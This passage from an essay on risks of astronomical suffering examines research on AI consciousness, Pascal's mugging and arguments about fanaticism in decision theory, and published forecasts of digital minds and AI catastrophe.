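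| Many of them suffer severely (0.3) | Developers keep pain-like states because they improve performance | Developers check for such states and remove them at little cost |
| For a long time, nobody stops it (0.2) | Factory farming keeps growing; laws rule out protection for AI systems; one power gains lasting control | Countries abolish factory farming; lawmakers act soon after evidence of AI suffering appears |
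| It spreads beyond Earth (0.1) | Self-sufficient industry or large computing centres in space | Repeated failure to run anything in space without supplies from Earth |

Researchers are studying whether digital minds can suffer, but they disagree about how much they can find out. *The state of AI consciousness research* reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind employ people to study AI consciousness, and argues that experiments can narrow the range of plausible answers. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that science will never settle the question, because it concerns first-person experience. Asking the systems doesn't help much because, as *AI and Consciousness* (2026) points out, developers usually steer what they say about their own consciousness.

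Several promising findings have not held up well. *Qualiaphobic artificial neural networks (and why to build them)* (Hoel, 2026) cites claims that language models can observe their own internal states, which later work found to be confounded. In September 2026, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg reported a "pain axis", an internal representation of harm to the model itself that models supposedly act to relieve. They changed the paper's title and interpretation eleven days later, and other researchers questioned whether the representation caused the relief-seeking.

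Applying theories of the human brain to software causes a similar problem. Global workspace theory links consciousness to a central store of information that many specialised processes can use. *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) describes how Gurnee and colleagues searched Claude Sonnet 4.5 for something similar, namely internal representations that the model is ready to put into words. But according to Hoel, the debate is now about whether such work bends the theory to make it fit, which repeats the earlier complaint about reinterpretation. Hoel also notes that the estimates in *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) range from 1% to 80% depending on the assumptions.

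The premise that digital minds can suffer cannot be tested without an accepted theory of consciousness. Even proof that no current model feels anything would not rule out suffering in other designs, and a positive result would need a test that researchers accept. Evidence can still change the credence given to the premise. In the example, certainty would only double the product, from 0.0009 to 0.0018, while a credence of 0.05 would cut it to a tenth, 0.00009.

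Observers can count programs without knowing which of them, if any, are digital minds. *The Vatican, AI legal personhood, and Claude's constitution* reports that the company Eon Systems has run an emulation of a fly's brain in a virtual environment, and that thousands of AI agents joined Moltbook, a social network for bots, where many appeared to debate consciousness. Design choices may be a better indicator of how many digital minds there are than counts of programs. Hoel proposes building AI that fits theories of consciousness as badly as possible, and expects many developers to adopt such designs as a precaution. If they did, credence in a very large number of digital minds capable of suffering should fall, even if nobody had settled whether such minds are possible.

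How severely digital minds would suffer is harder to find out, because there is no agreed unit of suffering even for humans. Companies' treatment of AI systems is only indirect evidence. Hoel cites an Anthropic document from May 2026 as proposing that individual context windows, roughly single conversations, could count as beings with moral status. But he predicts that many companies will never admit that their models might be conscious. Outside interest is growing. *Functional emotions and the Pope's encyclical on AI* reports new grants for research on AI sentience and a discussion of AI consciousness by Pope Leo XIV. Such concern makes it more likely that someone would notice severe suffering, but does not show how common such suffering would be.

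Legal protection for AI systems would be a more direct sign that people might stop such suffering. Since 2024, Utah has barred its government from recognising AI systems as legal persons. The law still allows welfare rules, but it makes protection through legal personhood harder. Some people worried about AI safety also resist protection. Hoel, for example, argues that granting AI systems rights would rapidly disempower humans. If this view spreads, even good evidence of suffering might not lead to protection.

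Factory farming provides a longer record of how people respond to suffering that benefits them. In 1999 the European Union adopted a ban on barren battery cages for hens, which took full effect in 2012. Meanwhile, the number of land animals killed for meat worldwide kept rising. A sustained fall in that number would be evidence that people eventually act against such suffering, particularly if the fall came from moral concern rather than cheaper substitutes.

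Ten years without change, however, would be very weak evidence about whether a harmful system could last for thousands of years. Suppose a system has either a 20% or a 0.1% chance of ending in each century. It would have a 97.8% chance of surviving the next decade in the first case and a 99.99% chance in the second. Ten uneventful years would therefore multiply the odds that the system is the more durable kind by only 1.02. If it ended within the decade, the odds that it was the less durable kind would rise by a factor of about 220. Early reform can be strong evidence against durability, but the only way to confirm that a system will last thousands of years is to wait.

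The early stages of space settlement are the easiest part of the example to observe. Crews have lived on the International Space Station continuously since 2000, but they depend on supplies from Earth. For digital minds, the number of people in space matters less than whether machines there can produce power, computers and replacement parts. Developments over the next decade could show whether such industry is practical near Earth, but not whether settlers would reach other stars or take suffering minds with them, because the last premise assumes a world in which such minds already exist and nobody has helped them.

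## Tiny probabilities multiplied by enormous stakes

Suppose evidence over the next decade led a proponent to cut the probability in the five-premise example from 0.0009 to one in a billion. With 10^20 lives at stake, the expected number of suffering lives would still be 10^11, about as many as all the humans ever born. Many people feel that a small enough probability should be ignored, however large the stakes. Philosophers have examined this intuition through two stories about the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, and have found it very hard to turn into a rule.

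### From Pascal's wager to Pascal's mugging

Pascal argued that people should believe in God even if they think God's existence is improbable. Believers give up only some finite pleasures if God does not exist, but gain eternal happiness, which Pascal counted as infinitely good, if God does. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite reward, gives an infinite expected value, so the size of the probability makes no difference.

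A common reply to Pascal's wager is that Pascal considered only one of many possible gods. In *Pascal's Mugging* (2007), Yudkowsky mentions a "Professor God" who lets only atheists into heaven. If such a god is possible, disbelief also has infinite expected value, and one can argue that the two infinities cancel.

Yudkowsky then described a case without infinities. A stranger claims that our world is a computer simulation and that they have magic powers from outside it. They threaten to use these powers to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people unless you give them five dollars. The arrows are a notation for numbers too large to write out. 3^^3 is 3^27, or about 7.6 trillion. 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents with 7.6 trillion threes in it, and 3^^^^3 is far larger still.

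The stranger is almost certainly lying, but with so many potential victims, even a tiny chance that the threat is real still matters. Yudkowsky considers reasoners who use Solomonoff induction, a formal version of the rule that simpler hypotheses are more probable. Roughly, they find the shortest computer program that describes a hypothesis and halve its probability for each additional bit in the program. The stranger's magic might take thousands of bits to describe, which would make its probability extremely low. But the number of victims adds almost nothing to the program's length, because a very short program can calculate 3^^^^3.

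The same effect occurs with smaller numbers. A stranger can change the threat from 10^100 victims to 10^1000 by adding one digit to the exponent. If that digit lowers the listener's credence by a factor of a thousand, the expected number of deaths still rises by a factor of 10^897. The threat can grow faster than the credence falls, so anyone who simply maximises expected value will pay once the number is large enough. Yudkowsky worried that if an AI system reasoned this way, slight differences between minute probabilities would override everything else in its calculations, and he had no satisfactory solution.

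*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) makes Pascal the victim and replaces the threat with an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which contains 10 livres, and promises to come back the next day with ten times as much. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance that he will. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times as much, but Pascal refuses because he sensibly thinks the man is far less likely to produce 20,000 livres than 100.

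The mugger now claims magical powers and offers happy days of life instead of money. Pascal puts no limit on their value, so he considers 2,000 happy days exactly a thousand times as good as two. He values the contents of the wallet at one happy day. Pressed for a number, he gives one chance in 10 quadrillion (10^16) that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise made that night, however extravagant. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. The expected gain is

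10^-16 × 10^18 = 100 happy days

in return for one, and Pascal hands over the wallet.

Pascal loses the argument when he states a single credence for every possible promise, although he had lowered his credence as the promised number of livres grew. The philosopher Peter Baumann (2009), not the Tobias Baumann who writes about s-risks, pointed out that the mugger names the prize only after Pascal has fixed the probability. If Pascal had heard the prize first, he could have given a credence below 10^-18 and kept his wallet, but he would have needed a reason for a credence that low. He had a reason to doubt the larger promises of livres, since a mugger is unlikely to own 20,000 of them, but a magician who can grant 10^16 happy days might find 10^18 no harder. Some writers therefore propose a penalty that lowers the credence in step with the number of lives at stake.

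### A mugger who cites research

Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* replaces the story's magic, which few people have trouble dismissing, with premises from research on humanity's long-term potential. In a pub, a stranger asks Pascal's descendant for a pint and hands over some academic papers. According to the papers, Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years and could support ten quadrillion (10^16) more human lives. The stranger then says that a secret organisation is about to release a disease that will kill everyone, and that the brewery that makes the beer is developing the only vaccine but needs another £2 to pay its electricity bill.

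Pascal thinks there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the plague is real and, if it is, a one-in-a-million chance that the claim about the brewery is true. The probability that both are true is 10^-15, so buying the pint saves an expected 10^-15 × 10^16 = 10 lives.

Pascal objects that humanity has a 99% chance of dying out in some other way before the billion years are over. The stranger divides the result by 100, which leaves a tenth of a life, or 2,000 days at the dialogue's figure of 20,000 days per life (the stranger mistakenly says two hundred). Thorstad's point about background risk would have helped Pascal more. With a constant 20% risk of extinction per century, Pascal could expect only about 4 × 10^9 more lives, and the pint would be worth about two hours of life, which might still be a fair exchange but would no longer make him a hero.

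Balfour's mugging resembles an s-risk argument more closely than the earlier muggings do. The enormous stakes come from published estimates, and the tiny probability comes from multiplying credences that nobody can show to be wrong. The main difference is that Pascal's only evidence about the brewery is the word of a stranger who wants a drink.

### Ways to refuse and what they cost

Bostrom's Pascal could have kept his wallet if he had thought that each further happy day adds less value and that the total can never exceed some limit. The mugger could then have promised more days but hardly any more value. Similarly, if badness has a limit, adding more suffering lives to an s-risk eventually adds hardly any badness. Suppose the badness of N suffering lives is N/(N + 10^12), which approaches its limit of 1 as N rises far above a trillion. On this scale, 10^20 suffering lives are only as bad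 as a trillion would be if each counted as much as the first. The expected total in the five-premise example falls from 9 × 10^16 to the equivalent of 9 × 10^8.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, set out the problems that such limits create. They particularly doubt that badness has a limit, since another year of misery does not seem less bad just because many others came before it. A limit also makes the importance of present choices depend on events that nobody can influence. Suppose that each of the 2 trillion farmed animals killed since 1970 counts as a suffering life. On the scale above, preventing one more such life would then matter only a ninth as much as it would if those animals had never lived.

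The same scale also leads to reckless gambles. Someone who used it would rather face a 90% chance of 10^30 suffering lives than 10^13 for certain, because both amounts are close to the limit. Beckstead and Thomas consider such extreme risk seeking especially implausible.

Another way to refuse is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero, as the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested in a 1714 letter. The Center for Reducing Suffering observes that any cut-off, whether one in a million, a billion or a trillion, seems somewhat arbitrary. A deeper problem is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely one describes it. A 50% chance of ten happy years is far above any sensible threshold, but those years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a probability below the threshold. Someone who ignored all of these possibilities would see no value in a 50%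 chance of ten happy years.

Beckstead and Thomas repair the rule with what they call tail discounting, which ignores only the extreme ends of the whole range of outcomes, except to break ties. If the threshold is one in a million, the rule ignores the very worst outcomes as long as their combined probability is below that. The repaired rule no longer depends on how finely outcomes are described, but it makes minute differences in probability decisive near the threshold. A chance of creating 10^80 good lives that was just below the threshold would be no better than a chance of creating one good life that was just above it.

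In *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, Lewis uses crossing the road to show a further problem with ignoring risks below a fixed threshold. By a rough estimate from British figures, crossing once without looking carries about an eight in a million chance of serious injury. People who ignored every risk below one in 100,000 would therefore never look. If they crossed once a day for 80 years, their chance of a serious injury would be about 20%. Under the same threshold, they would ignore the risk of each crossing but not the risk of the lifelong habit.

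Pascal could also answer the mugger's story with the opposite story, just as critics of the wager propose other gods. Perhaps the stranger will kill the simulated people only if someone pays. One reader of Yudkowsky's post suggested that the two possibilities cancel, and another replied that people keep their word more often than chance would predict. With finite stakes, even a slight difference in probability prevents the two from cancelling. If paying has a 10^-10 probability of saving 10^20 lives and a 0.999 × 10^-10 probability of causing 10^20 deaths, it still saves an expected 10^7 lives.

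Balfour's mugger applies this point to Pascal's everyday decisions. Pascal is choosing between two grocery shops, and the road to one of them passes an important diplomatic building. He might crash into an envoy about to conclude a treaty that would prevent nuclear war. Pascal answers that this shop has calming blue packaging, while the other's is bright orange and might one day provoke a politician into a rash decision. The mugger agrees that people can invent such stories about any action, but denies that the stories are all equally probable. Pascal will therefore have to consider the risk of human extinction before every errand.

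This is valid only if Pascal's credences are precise enough to distinguish between the shops. Someone with no evidence either way can reasonably give the two stories the same credence and choose the cheaper groceries. Cancellation is harder to defend when there is even weak evidence that an action helps more than it harms.

### An argument for fanaticism

A limit on value and a probability threshold both contradict fanaticism, the view in decision theory that any guaranteed outcome, however good, is worse than a tiny chance of a good enough outcome, however tiny the chance. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* describes a donor with $2,000 who can give it to a charity that will certainly use it to prevent a death from malaria, or to one whose research has a minute chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the distant future. Expected value theory favours the research even if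 its chance of success is one in 10^100.

Wilkinson also feels that this is wrong but doubts that the feeling is reliable. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of one in 100 as on evidence with a rate of one in a million. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. If people can intuitively treat a 1% chance as zero, their intuitions are a poor guide to smaller probabilities.

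One argument for fanaticism does not use expected values. Beckstead and Thomas present it with the example of a dying man who has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. This trade looks excellent, and so does the next, for 100 years with a probability of about 0.998. Each new ticket multiplies the years by ten and reduces the probability by 0.1%. The man dies that night after making 50,000 trades, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years with a probability below one in 10^21.

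The same steps work for suffering. A 99.9% chance of ten years of agony seems worse than one year for certain, and a 99.8% chance of a hundred years seems worse again. If every step makes the prospect worse, and if "worse than" is transitive, then the final prospect is worse than the first. It would then be right to accept a year of agony to avoid a less than one in 10^21 chance of 10^50,000 years of agony.

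To reject this conclusion, one has to reject a premise. One can hold that at some step a slight fall in probability outweighs any increase in the stakes. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity, and bounded value and tail discounting both lead to it. Or one can deny transitivity, the principle that if C is worse than B and B is worse than A, then C is worse than A.

They also show that timidity has strange consequences. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. It is changed so that 99% of wins save 10,000 people and the other 1% save 999. A second change raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. Each change seems to be an improvement. After a thousand of them, the raffle has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1003 people and otherwise saves nobody. Timid theories can imply that this is no better than the original raffle, so their supporters have to say which of the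 thousand changes was not an improvement.

Wilkinson concedes that some people will still find timidity easier to accept than fanaticism, and offers other arguments for fanaticism. One is that people who reject it must let their choices depend on remote events they cannot affect, including events in ancient Egypt.

The devil's argument is much weaker when the stakes have an upper limit. If the worst possible outcome is 10^20 suffering lives and the comparison starts with one, the devil can multiply by ten only twenty times. If each trade cut the probability by 0.1%, it would still be 98% after all twenty. To bring it down to 0.0009, each trade would have to cut it by about 30%, and to reach 10^-12, by 75%. Ten times the suffering at a quarter of the probability is still worse in expectation, but whether it is worse overall is much less obvious than in the devil's original offer.

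### An argument against it

Beckstead and Thomas also give an argument against fanaticism that develops the St Petersburg paradox. The St Petersburg game pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on without end. Each possible prize adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite even though every prize is finite.

Fanatics face a similar game even if they do not accept expected value theory. Fanaticism implies that for any prize x0, some prize x1 is so good that a 1/2 chance of it is better than x0 for certain. Likewise, some x2 is so good that a 1/4 chance of it is better than x1 for certain, some x3 is so good that a 1/8 chance of it is better than x2 for certain, and so on without end. The game pays x1 with a probability of 1/2, x2 with a probability of 1/4, x3 with a probability of 1/8 and so on.

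Playing this game is at least as good as having only its 1/4 chance of x2, which is better than getting x1 for certain. It is also at least as good as having only its 1/8 chance of x3, which is better than getting x2 for certain. By the same reasoning, the game is better than every prize it offers. A player who wins any of the prizes would trade it for another turn, and would then want to trade the next prize too. If the prizes are periods of suffering, the game is worse than every possible result, so the player will be relieved whatever happens.

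To avoid this, fanatics must give up a very plausible principle. They could either deny that one gamble is at least as good as another when it turns out at least as well in every case, or accept that a gamble can be better than every one of its possible outcomes. Fanaticism also brings back Pascal's original wager, because if a tiny probability of a large enough finite reward is better than a guaranteed one, then the same probability of an infinite reward must be better too.

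*On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) examines Beckstead and Thomas's argument about distant events and a related one by Wilkinson. The general principles behind both arguments are inconsistent with fanaticism, but restricted versions of those principles support it. Russell concludes that all the consistent views are very strange.

In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) suggests that rationality may require people neither to give tiny probabilities potentially unlimited weight, as fanatics hold, nor to give them only limited weight, as anti-fanatics hold. On this view, people may reasonably have no settled preference between a sure thing and an extreme long shot.

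A proponent who thinks physics limits the total amount of suffering still has to explain why a particular small chance of 10^20 suffering lives should get its full expected weight, but does not have to play the endless game or defend fanaticism in general.

### Whether s-risk arguments are muggings

Proponents say their arguments are not Pascal's muggings. Daniel contrasts credences based on evidence with Pascal's arbitrary choice of one hell. The difference is real, because evidence can make one outcome more likely than its opposite, so that the two do not cancel out. Factory farming is some evidence that people would tolerate the suffering of digital minds, and no comparable evidence suggests that people would be unusually kind to them. But the argument also requires that software can suffer, and factory farming is not evidence of that.

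The Center for Reducing Suffering accepts that ignoring extremely unlikely events may be the only sane way to keep using expected value, but argues that s-risks are not that unlikely. It gives no threshold, so readers can't check that claim. The probability in the five-premise example, 0.0009, is 900 times a threshold of one in a million. Vinding's figures for the pathway through self-improving AI multiply to about 0.00000004, which is below that threshold but above one in a billion.

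*Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, a forum post that defends such thresholds, complains that people now use "Pascal's mugging" for any argument with low probabilities and huge stakes. Lewis has the same worry about people who think that working on a risk of one in 1,000 means falling for Pascal's wager. Lewis suggests that nobody should raise the objection against risks of one in a million or more, because people routinely guard against risks of that size and others consider them prudent:

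- Jet engines fail about once in 400,000 flight hours, and a failure causes a fatal crash on fewer than one flight in a million. Pilots still practise for it and plan for it before every take-off.
- In an election with more than ten million voters, the chance that one vote decides the result is often below one in a million. Many people vote for the good of the whole country and do not seem irrational.
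- Astronomers search for asteroids that could devastate the planet, although the chance of such an impact is between one in a million and one in ten million per century.

The aviation example supports proponents less than it seems to. Airlines operate millions of flights a year, so a one-in-a-million risk per flight means several crashes a year, which safety engineers can count. An s-risk, by contrast, would happen once or not at all. Asteroid defence is a better comparison because it also concerns a single planetary disaster, but astronomers can estimate that risk from past impacts. Lewis also leaves open whether different rules apply at probabilities like 10^-60. The examples show that a probability of 0.0009 is not too small to matter if there is good reason to believe the figure.

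### What one action changes

Critics answer that a decision depends on how much one action changes the probability of the outcome, so the probability itself should not be compared with a threshold. An action that lowers the probability in the five-premise example by 10^-12, from 0.0009 to 0.000899999999, still saves 10^-12 × 10^20 = 10^8 lives in expectation.

Writers on existential risk have seriously made calculations of this kind. Tarsney quotes one from 2013 in which Bostrom starts with a possible 10^52 future lives and gives that figure a 1% chance of being correct. Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point is worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives, or 10^20 lives. His figures actually multiply to 10^30. Critics have good reason to distrust the method, because an error by a factor of ten billion made no difference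 to the conclusion.

The next table uses invented numbers to show how the change in probability depends on whose work one counts. The assumptions are that the roughly 50 people who work on s-risks could together reduce the probability of 0.0009 by one per cent of its value, they contribute equally, and a career lasts 2,000 working weeks.

| Work | Reduction in probability | Expected suffering lives prevented |
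|---|---|---|
| All 50 careers | 9 × 10^-6 | 9 × 10^14 |
| One career | 1.8 × 10^-7 | 1.8 × 10^13 |
| One week of one career | 9 × 10^-11 | 9 × 10^9 |

With a threshold of one in a million, the field as a whole deserves support, but none of its members has a reason to work in it. The road crossings raised the same problem. Lewis therefore considers a looser rule, under which a risk reduction escapes the objection if at least one reasonable way of dividing it up reaches one in a million. All three rows would pass that test when counted as parts of the field's work.

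Tarsney argues that people should care about how well things turn out rather than about the difference they personally make. A voter's candidate may already have a 50% chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly. Neither victory nor defeat is improbable, so a rule that ignores improbable outcomes does not exclude either of them. Tarsney shows that for such choices, both bounded utility and tail discounting can be as fanatical as expected value theory. Likewise, in the five-premise example, if 0.0009 is above the threshold, tail discounting still gives full weight to a reduction of 10^-12.

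If critics instead apply the threshold to the change in probability, they face a different absurdity. Imagine someone who always accepts a small sure benefit in return for a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of an s-risk. After a million such bargains, the s-risk is certain, and if it is bad enough, the person is far worse off than before the first bargain, despite the million small benefits. In a related general result, Tarsney proves that no theory can fully satisfy the intuition against fanaticism if it also avoids circular preferences, respects a minimal rule that better outcomes make better prospects, and allows that any outcome could be better or worse.

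No threshold therefore does quite what critics want. They have a stronger case if they question how anyone could know that an action changes a probability by 10^-12. A voter knows which candidate the vote will help, and past elections give a rough idea of how often the result is close. Someone who spends a week on s-risk research has no comparable record. The week might reduce the risk slightly or increase it, for instance by giving a malicious person an idea. If the chances were 50.1% and 49.9% and the two effects were equally large, the expected benefit would be only 0.2% of what it would be if the week certainly helped. With the table's figures, that is still 1.8 × 10^7 lives. But without evidence that the chance of helping is 50.1% rather than 49.9%, no one knows whether the expected effect is good or bad.

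Arguments from high stakes do not always rely on such small probabilities. The mathematician Timothy Gowers, who joined the advisory panel of a new institute that aims to involve mathematicians in AI safety, reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians can reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved is over eight million. This counts only people alive today and assumes the risk falls by 0.1 percentage points. If a 10% risk instead fell by 0.1% of its value, the figure would be about 800,000.

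Gowers's calculation is not a Pascal's mugging, because it relies on neither an astronomically large population nor an extremely small probability. Its weak point is the assumption that mathematicians can reduce the risk by that much, which nobody has shown. Dividing the credit would also make the probabilities small again. If a thousand mathematicians shared it equally, each would reduce the risk by one in a million and save an expected 8,000 people.

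Proponents cannot copy the whole calculation, because an s-risk by definition involves far more suffering than today's population could experience. But they could avoid relying on the smallest probabilities. If a law or treaty lowered the chance of an s-risk from 0.0009 to 0.0008, it would prevent an expected 10^9 suffering lives even if the s-risk involved only 10^13. Proponents would have to show that a law or treaty could have such an effect, but that is a more ordinary task than justifying a decision to multiply 10^-12 by 10^20.

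People can also use astronomical stakes to argue for creating digital minds. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a cosmos filled with blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to achieve it. The arithmetic would be the same as in the five-premise example, with bliss in place of suffering. Suppose someone gives a blissful life as much weight as a suffering one, and creating digital minds has a 0.0009 chance of leading to 10^20 suffering lives and a 0.001 chance of leading to 10^20 blissful ones. The expected balance is 10^16 lives in favour of going ahead. If the chance of the blissful outcome were 0.0008 instead, the balance would be 10^16 lives against.

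## What probabilities people have given and how reliable they are

In the example of blissful and suffering digital minds, changing one probability from 0.001 to 0.0008 turned an argument for creating them into an argument against creating them. Published estimates of s-risks are much less precise than that. Most are comparisons rather than numbers, and people who seem to disagree are sometimes estimating different things.

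### Estimates of s-risks themselves

80,000 Hours guesses that outcomes worse than human extinction are much less likely than extinction, which is partly why it concentrates on extinction. Daniel thinks s-risks are "not much more unlikely" than extinction caused by AI. These views are closer than they look, because the historical definition of an s-risk includes outcomes that many people would not call worse than extinction, such as a universe Daniel mentions that is one quarter suffering and three quarters happiness. 80,000 Hours is also far less dismissive of vast suffering under this looser definition.

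80,000 Hours says the probability of astronomical suffering might be low because people may have strong incentives to prevent it, and because agents in general seek happiness and avoid suffering. The second reason applies only to victims who have some power. Chickens also try to avoid suffering, but farmers still keep many of them in battery cages.

Daniel puts the burden of proof on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks, although AI could cause extinction without creating any minds that suffer. Estimating the probability of an s-risk from this comparison also requires a probability of extinction, and estimates of that vary enormously. Rose Hadshar, in a summary written with the Forecasting Research Institute, lists estimates from 10% (Toby Ord, for an existential catastrophe from AI by 2120) down to 0.0005% (Fodor, also for 2120). If an s-risk were a tenth as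 likely as these outcomes, its probability would be between 1% and 0.00005%. The 0.09% from the five-premise example falls within that range, but so would almost any figure a proponent or a moderate critic might choose.

### Forecasts about digital minds

Better data exist on the first two premises of the example, that digital minds can suffer and that people or AI systems make very many of them. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including 18 researchers on digital minds, 18 specialists in AI research and policy, 20 philosophers and other academics, and 7 professional forecasters. Caviola and Saad told respondents to count only digital minds with a welfare capacity (roughly, how well or badly life can go for a being) at least about as high as a typical human's.

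| Question | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Someone will create one at some point | 73% |
| Someone will create one by 2030 | 20% |
| By 2040 | 40% |
| By 2050 | 50% |
| By 2100 | 65% |

The five-premise example gave the first two premises a joint credence of 0.15. Replacing this with 0.73 would raise the product from 0.0009 to about 0.0044. But 0.73 is too high for these premises, because a system could have experiences without being able to suffer, and creating one digital mind is not the same as creating very many. Assuming that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040, the median participant expected digital minds to have the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation. That would be very fast growth, but the example's 10^20 lives are a hundred billion times as many.

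The survey is less helpful on the later premises. Participants disagreed on whether the lives of digital minds would be good or bad overall, though they leaned slightly towards good. Optimists argued that developers could design minds for well-being and that digital minds might be able to modify themselves, while pessimists cited neglect, mistreatment and suffering during training. A slightly positive total is still compatible with an s-risk on the historical definition. Participants also expected the public to underestimate how much digital minds could suffer or flourish, and to give only moderate support to basic protections within ten years of the first digital mind. Those answers bear on whether anyone would stop the suffering, but only in that first decade.

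Caviola and Saad warn that people who find digital minds plausible or important were probably more likely to take part. The median probability of a digital mind by 2040 was about 50% among both the digital-minds researchers and the AI specialists, 35% among the philosophers and other academics, and 15% among the professional forecasters, though there were only seven forecasters, too few to prove much. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, surveyed a larger and more representative sample of AI researchers, and members of the American public. According to Caviola and Saad, the median respondent in both groups gave an even chance of AI systems with subjective experience by 2050, which matches their own result. This suggests that the selection of participants did not distort the estimates of timing very much. It does not show that any of the three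 groups is right, and the public is unlikely to have evidence that the researchers lack.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In a much larger exercise, specialists in a danger were also more worried about it than forecasters were. From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four stages, participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and revised them. The organisers paid for persuasive arguments as well as for accuracy.

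Nobody can check in time whether a forecast for 2100 was accurate. Before the tournament, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that slow feedback makes ordinary forecasting tournaments a poor fit for such questions. The organisers therefore rewarded people for predicting the other participants' answers to questions about dates after 2030.

The table gives the median AI forecasts that Hadshar reports. Catastrophe here means more than 10% of humans die within five years, and extinction means fewer than 5,000 survive.

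| Outcome caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion, although both had incentives to share their best arguments. The two groups also agreed on many of the short-run questions. Morris (2023) points out in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* that the answers to those questions will therefore not show which group is right about 2100.

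Some of the disagreement may reflect temperament or social circle rather than evidence about AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* notes that people who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Commenters on the announcement pointed out that 42% of the experts, but only 9% of the superforecasters, had attended an effective altruism meetup. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas.

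The people who best predicted the other participants' answers gave much lower estimates themselves, which seems to favour the sceptics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that, among superforecasters, the best fifth at this task put the probability of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 0.4% and the worst fifth put it at 7%. Among experts, the figures were 1.1% and 32%. People who understand their opponents' arguments may well judge better. But Hadshar notes that the superforecasters beat the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, whom many of them knew from years of discussing forecasts. And nobody has shown that skill at guessing other people's answers carries over to predicting events many decades away.

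The first real check came when some short-run questions were resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's.

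Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts had given them 24.6%. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, and the experts 8.6%.

Forecasters' short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with their views on the long-run risks. Neither the superforecasters' good record nor the experts' smaller errors on AI is therefore a strong reason to prefer that group's figure (0.38% and 3%, respectively), and neither figure is an estimate of suffering.

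### Very small probabilities

The Institute also asked members of the public to estimate the chance of human extinction, in one version as a percentage and in another as odds, such as one in a thousand. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that the odds version produced estimates nearly a million times lower. Another commenter suspected that the difference came mostly from the examples of very unlikely events that accompanied the odds. An employee of the Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but nobody had yet tested that.

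A change of that size would move the probability in the five-premise example from 0.0009 to about one in a billion. The example is partly protected from this kind of change because its separate credences lie between 0.1 and 0.5, a range people have more practice estimating. Anyone who checks the result by estimating the probability of the whole scenario directly has to give a tiny number, which is exposed to this kind of change.

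Morris writes that people mostly treat very small probabilities as zero, but overweight them once asked to think about the possibility. People who have never heard of s-risks may therefore give them too little credence, while people who study them professionally may give them too much. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* summarises research showing that people tend to overestimate rare events and avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. This is partly because an answer can fall below an honest estimate of 0.1% by at most 0.1 percentage points, but can exceed it by up to 99.9. If nine people answer 0.1% and a tenth answers 5%, the average is 0.59%, almost six times the answer that nine of them gave. The median is still 0.1%, so the tournament's medians avoid this distortion, though not a bias that most forecasters share.

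Morris describes plans to measure how well people handle such small probabilities. Forecasters might say whether a risk is larger or smaller than the risk of being struck by lightning, or make predictions about simulated worlds in which researchers know the true probabilities. Until such methods work, a forecaster who says 0.001% may be unable to distinguish it from 0.000001%. Some advocates of precaution conclude that people who can't tell the two apart should act on the higher figure. A reader of Morris's post replied that people who really believe 0.000001% will say 0.001% far more often than the reverse, because they so rarely think about anything that improbable.

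### Forecasts decades ahead

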